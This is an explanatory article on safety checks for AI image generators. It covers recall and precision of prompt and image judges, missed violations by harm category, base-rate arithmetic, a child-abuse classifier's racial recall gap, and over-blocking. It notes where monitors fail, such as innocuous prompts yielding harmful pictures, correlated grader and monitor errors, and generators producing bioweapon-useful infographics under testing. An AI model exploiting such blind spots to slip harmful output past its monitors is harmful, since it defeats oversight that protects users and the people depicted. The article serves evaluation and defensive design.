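| Pictures that broke a rule | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
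| Violations caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violations caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed violations as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

In instant mode, the image check missed 87 violations. If the two checks made their mistakes independently, the prompt check would have missed about 20 of those 87, but it missed 27. In thinking mode, the expected number missed by both checks was 56 and the actual number was 58. The two checks are therefore close to independent. A second vision-language model would probably add less than the prompt check does, since such models often misread the same pictures.

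But these prompts were written to cause trouble. The prompt "a cook talks to a guest" contains nothing for the prompt check to flag, so if the generator produces a threatening picture, only the image check can stop it.

Thinking mode cut the share of violating pictures by more than two thirds, but the share that got past both checks hardly changed. The checks would apparently have caught most of the prevented violations anyway. The main benefit is that fewer users end up without a picture, since blocked violations made up 21% of all pictures in instant mode and 6% in thinking mode.

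The judge's recall fell from 96.1% to 87.5% with thinking mode, but that drop alone doesn't show that thinking mode is less safe. A developer who changes the generator should therefore compare both the judge's recall and the share of harmful pictures that reach users.

### Different kinds of harm

OpenAI tested two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, on another set of prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. After all checks, 1.09% of the prompts led to an unsafe picture with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences is statistically significant. Both new versions improved more clearly on Images 2.0 by answering more prompts with a safe picture and blocking fewer.

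The 1.64% for Images 2.0 is almost twice the 0.9% from its own system card. OpenAI doesn't explain the gap, but the prompts or the grading presumably changed. Figures from different system cards therefore can't show whether a generator has become safer.

The table breaks down the Sunburst results. The last column is calculated from OpenAI's figures and leaves out prompts for which the generator produced a safe picture.

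| Kind of harm | Prompts that led to an unsafe picture | Unsafe pictures shown, as a share of those shown or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 2.9% |
| Political | 0.35% | 3.7% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 4.8% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 6.2% |
| Other | 1.64% | 6.4% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.86% | 22% |
| Extremism | 0.00% | 0% |

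The checks were far better at stopping sexual pictures than pictures about wrongdoing. OpenAI doesn't describe the wrongdoing pictures, but some may look harmless to anyone who doesn't know what they are for. The last column is approximate because some blocked requests might have produced harmless pictures.

The perfect result for extremism is weak evidence because the reported percentages fit a set of just 39 prompts, and a system that fails 7% of the time could plausibly pass all 39.

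OpenAI doesn't give a separate figure for likeness. It counts compromising pictures of real people under "other", along with religious figures and attempts to trick the system. No row in the table covers a skew across many pictures, such as when nearly all the scientists shown are men.

OpenAI acknowledges that its automatic labels may contain errors and that the findings apply only to these prompts and this version of the system. As in other tests graded by models, if the grader and the monitor make the same mistake, the test counts it as a success.

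The results also depend on what OpenAI's policies prohibit. OpenAI's figure for political content is 0.35%, yet NewsGuard got an OpenAI generator to illustrate most of the false claims it tested about election candidates. Both results can be right because a misleading picture doesn't necessarily break the rule the grader applied.

### What each layer can reach

| Layer | Harm it can stop | Harm it can't stop | If the weights are public |
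|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the prompt | Harm or people named in the request | Harm that the generator adds | Anyone can remove it |
| Rewriting the prompt | The same, and the user still gets a picture | Harm that the generator adds to the new prompt | Anyone can remove it |
| Checking uploads and instructions together | Harmful edits of a photograph | A lack of consent, unless the system has a record | Anyone can remove it |
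| Checking the finished picture | Visible harm, including threatening arrangements | Harm that the judge overlooks, or that depends on other pictures or outside facts | Anyone can remove it |
| Changing the weights | Harm like that in the training examples | Harm that depends on consent or later use | It stays until someone retrains the model |

A company that releases its weights should test the generator with all outside checks switched off. OpenAI keeps its weights private, but its figures show how much difference such checks can make. Without them, 22% of the instant-mode pictures would have been harmful instead of 0.9%.

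A company that keeps a model's weights private can correct a mistake later by adding a rule to the monitor's instructions, which can apply from the next request. If it releases the weights, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

### The arithmetic of rare violations

People make 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's generators, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Suppose one picture in 10,000 breaks a rule, and a judge catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable pictures. These three rates are assumptions, since OpenAI doesn't publish them for ordinary traffic.

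There would be 400,000 violations a week. The judge would catch 380,000 and miss 20,000. It would also block about 40 million acceptable pictures. Its precision is

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

where $p$ is the share of pictures that break a rule, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of acceptable pictures that the judge flags. The result is 0.94%, so more than 99 of every 100 blocked pictures would be acceptable.

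Better recall hardly changes this, since a judge that caught every violation would still have a precision of only 1%. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise precision to 49%, but few judges in published tests come close to a rate that low.

People couldn't review all these flags either. At ten seconds per picture, 40 million flags would keep about 2,800 reviewers busy full-time.

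A second judge could check only the flagged pictures, and the system would block only those that both judges flag. If the second judge had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the system would block 400,000 acceptable pictures instead of 40 million. But missed violations would rise from 20,000 to 39,000, because the second judge would release some pictures that the first had correctly flagged. If the two judges tended to make the same mistakes, the second would clear fewer of the false alarms.

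By contrast, any one of ChatGPT's checks can block a picture. This raises recall but also increases false alarms. Two independent checks that each wrongly flag 1% of acceptable pictures would together block almost 80 million a week.

A company can choose a different arrangement for each rule. For a rule against undressing people in uploaded photographs, one objection should be enough. For a rule against gore, where a mistake is less serious and many acceptable pictures resemble violations, requiring two makes more sense.

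### Precision in a child-safety classifier

On November 16, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. The company offers it free to organizations it has approved. Precision is very important because this material is rare among uploads and a false alarm can lead to an innocent person being accused.

OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded pictures than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) adds that each flag was about twice as likely to be correct, which follows from the first figure. If the old tool flagged 10,000 pictures and 1,000 of them were abusive, the new one would flag 5,200, including the same 1,000. Precision would rise from 10% to 19%, but measuring recall alone would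 show no improvement.

Companies that tried the classifier early reported different kinds of results. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the high-confidence flags were previously unidentified abuse material. The video service invideo AI said one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, which makes moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations.

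The 90% is recall for one kind of picture, and the 72% is precision for flags above a high cutoff. The share of cases that led to a ban also depends on the service's own rules. Another company can't use any of these figures to predict precision on its own service.

OpenAI also published recall by race, estimated age and sex. The main signal caught 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test, so it missed images tagged as showing Black children about two and a half to four times as often.

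Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that, if the test images are representative, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. They praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and expect the company to investigate its causes and reduce it. Makers of similar classifiers don't publish such figures, so outsiders can't tell whether their tools do better.

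### Acceptable pictures that the system blocks

The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't include a figure for over-blocking. The tests couldn't measure it because all the prompts were meant to produce violations.

Individual complaints give some idea of how over-blocking looks to users. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports requesting six pictures through the API with moderation set to "low" and getting none, although ChatGPT had always allowed such requests. According to the error message, the check on the finished picture had found sexual content.

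The system never showed the blocked pictures, so the developer couldn't tell whether the generator had drawn something unacceptable or the check had been too strict. OpenAI could find out by having people look at a sample of them. The judge or the rule needs work if most are acceptable, and the generator needs work if most are violations that nobody requested.

A company can measure over-blocking before release by testing the system with acceptable requests that come close to breaking a rule, such as a theater poster with a raised knife, a surgical diagram, a nude statue or a father washing a baby. For each rule, the company should count how many requests the system refuses, how many finished pictures it blocks, and how often it makes something milder than requested without saying so. The last count is especially important in thinking mode, because a system that rewrites requests can spoil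 a harmless picture without blocking anything.

### Finding what the checks missed

In the example with 4 billion pictures, users receive about 3.96 billion, of which 20,000 are missed violations, or about one in 198,000. A random sample of 300 would almost certainly contain none, and even a sample of 100,000 would probably contain none.

Sampling pictures that the judge almost flagged helps reviewers find missed violations. Suppose half of the missed violations, or 10,000, are among the 4 million passed pictures with the highest scores. One in 400 of these pictures would be a violation, and reviewers who examined 4,000 of them would find about ten.

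The other half got low scores because the judge detected nothing wrong with them. To find these, a company needs reports from users, people who appear in the pictures and outside researchers. New test prompts based on those reports can show whether a case was a single mistake or part of a pattern.

Some harms take an expert to recognize. In testing Images 2.0, OpenAI tried to get the model to produce pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances like biological toxins. A bioweapons expert concluded that a few of them were accurate enough to be useful, though an ordinary reviewer might not have noticed the danger.

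OpenAI responded by writing a version of its biological safety policy for images and testing the monitor on 772 pictures. It says recall and precision were comparable to those of its text-based systems, but gives no figures. It also reviews conversations afterward and sometimes suspends accounts that show a pattern of misuse.

### A release checklist

1. Test every kind of harm separately. Use about 300 prompts for each, as in a test of the judge. Include innocent prompts that can produce harmful pictures, and test skew on sets of pictures.
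2. Publish both error rates for each kind of harm, along with the number of prompts. Where enough data exist, report them for different groups of people in the pictures.
3. Have people label a sample without seeing the judge's verdict, and let outsiders such as the Brennan Center run their own tests. Plan for human review after release too. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organizations get OpenAI's child-safety classifier only if they can review flagged content and report it to the US clearinghouse for such cases.
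4. Let users appeal, and tell them which rule they supposedly broke and at which stage. Give people who appear in pictures a separate way to complain, because a neighbor whose face someone misused may not have an account.
5. Decide before testing which results would delay the release. Afterwards, a disappointing number is easy to explain away.
6. Repeat the tests whenever the rules, the judge or the generator changes.

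When people review the system's mistakes, the cause determines what the developer should change.

| What the reviewers find | What to change |
|---|---|
| They disagree about whether the picture breaks the rule | Reword the rule |
| They agree that it breaks the rule, but see no harm in it | Narrow the rule or add an exception |
| The judge gets a visible fact wrong | Retrain or replace the judge |
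| The judge gets the facts right and the verdict wrong | Split the rule into preconditions, and retrain the judge if that fails |
| The judge is right, but the generator keeps drawing such pictures | Retrain the generator |
| The verdict depends on a fact that the system doesn't have | Collect that fact, for example through a consent record |

Rewording is usually the easiest change to try, but it has limits. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, from October 2025, describes two text models that classify content by reasoning from a written policy. It reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. The two models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, got nearly the same scores on two moderation tests, so choosing the larger one didn't help much.

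Collecting that many labels makes sense for a rule that rarely changes and covers a common or severe harm. If a company still revises its knife rule every month, the labels would soon be out of date, so the company would do better to improve the wording first.
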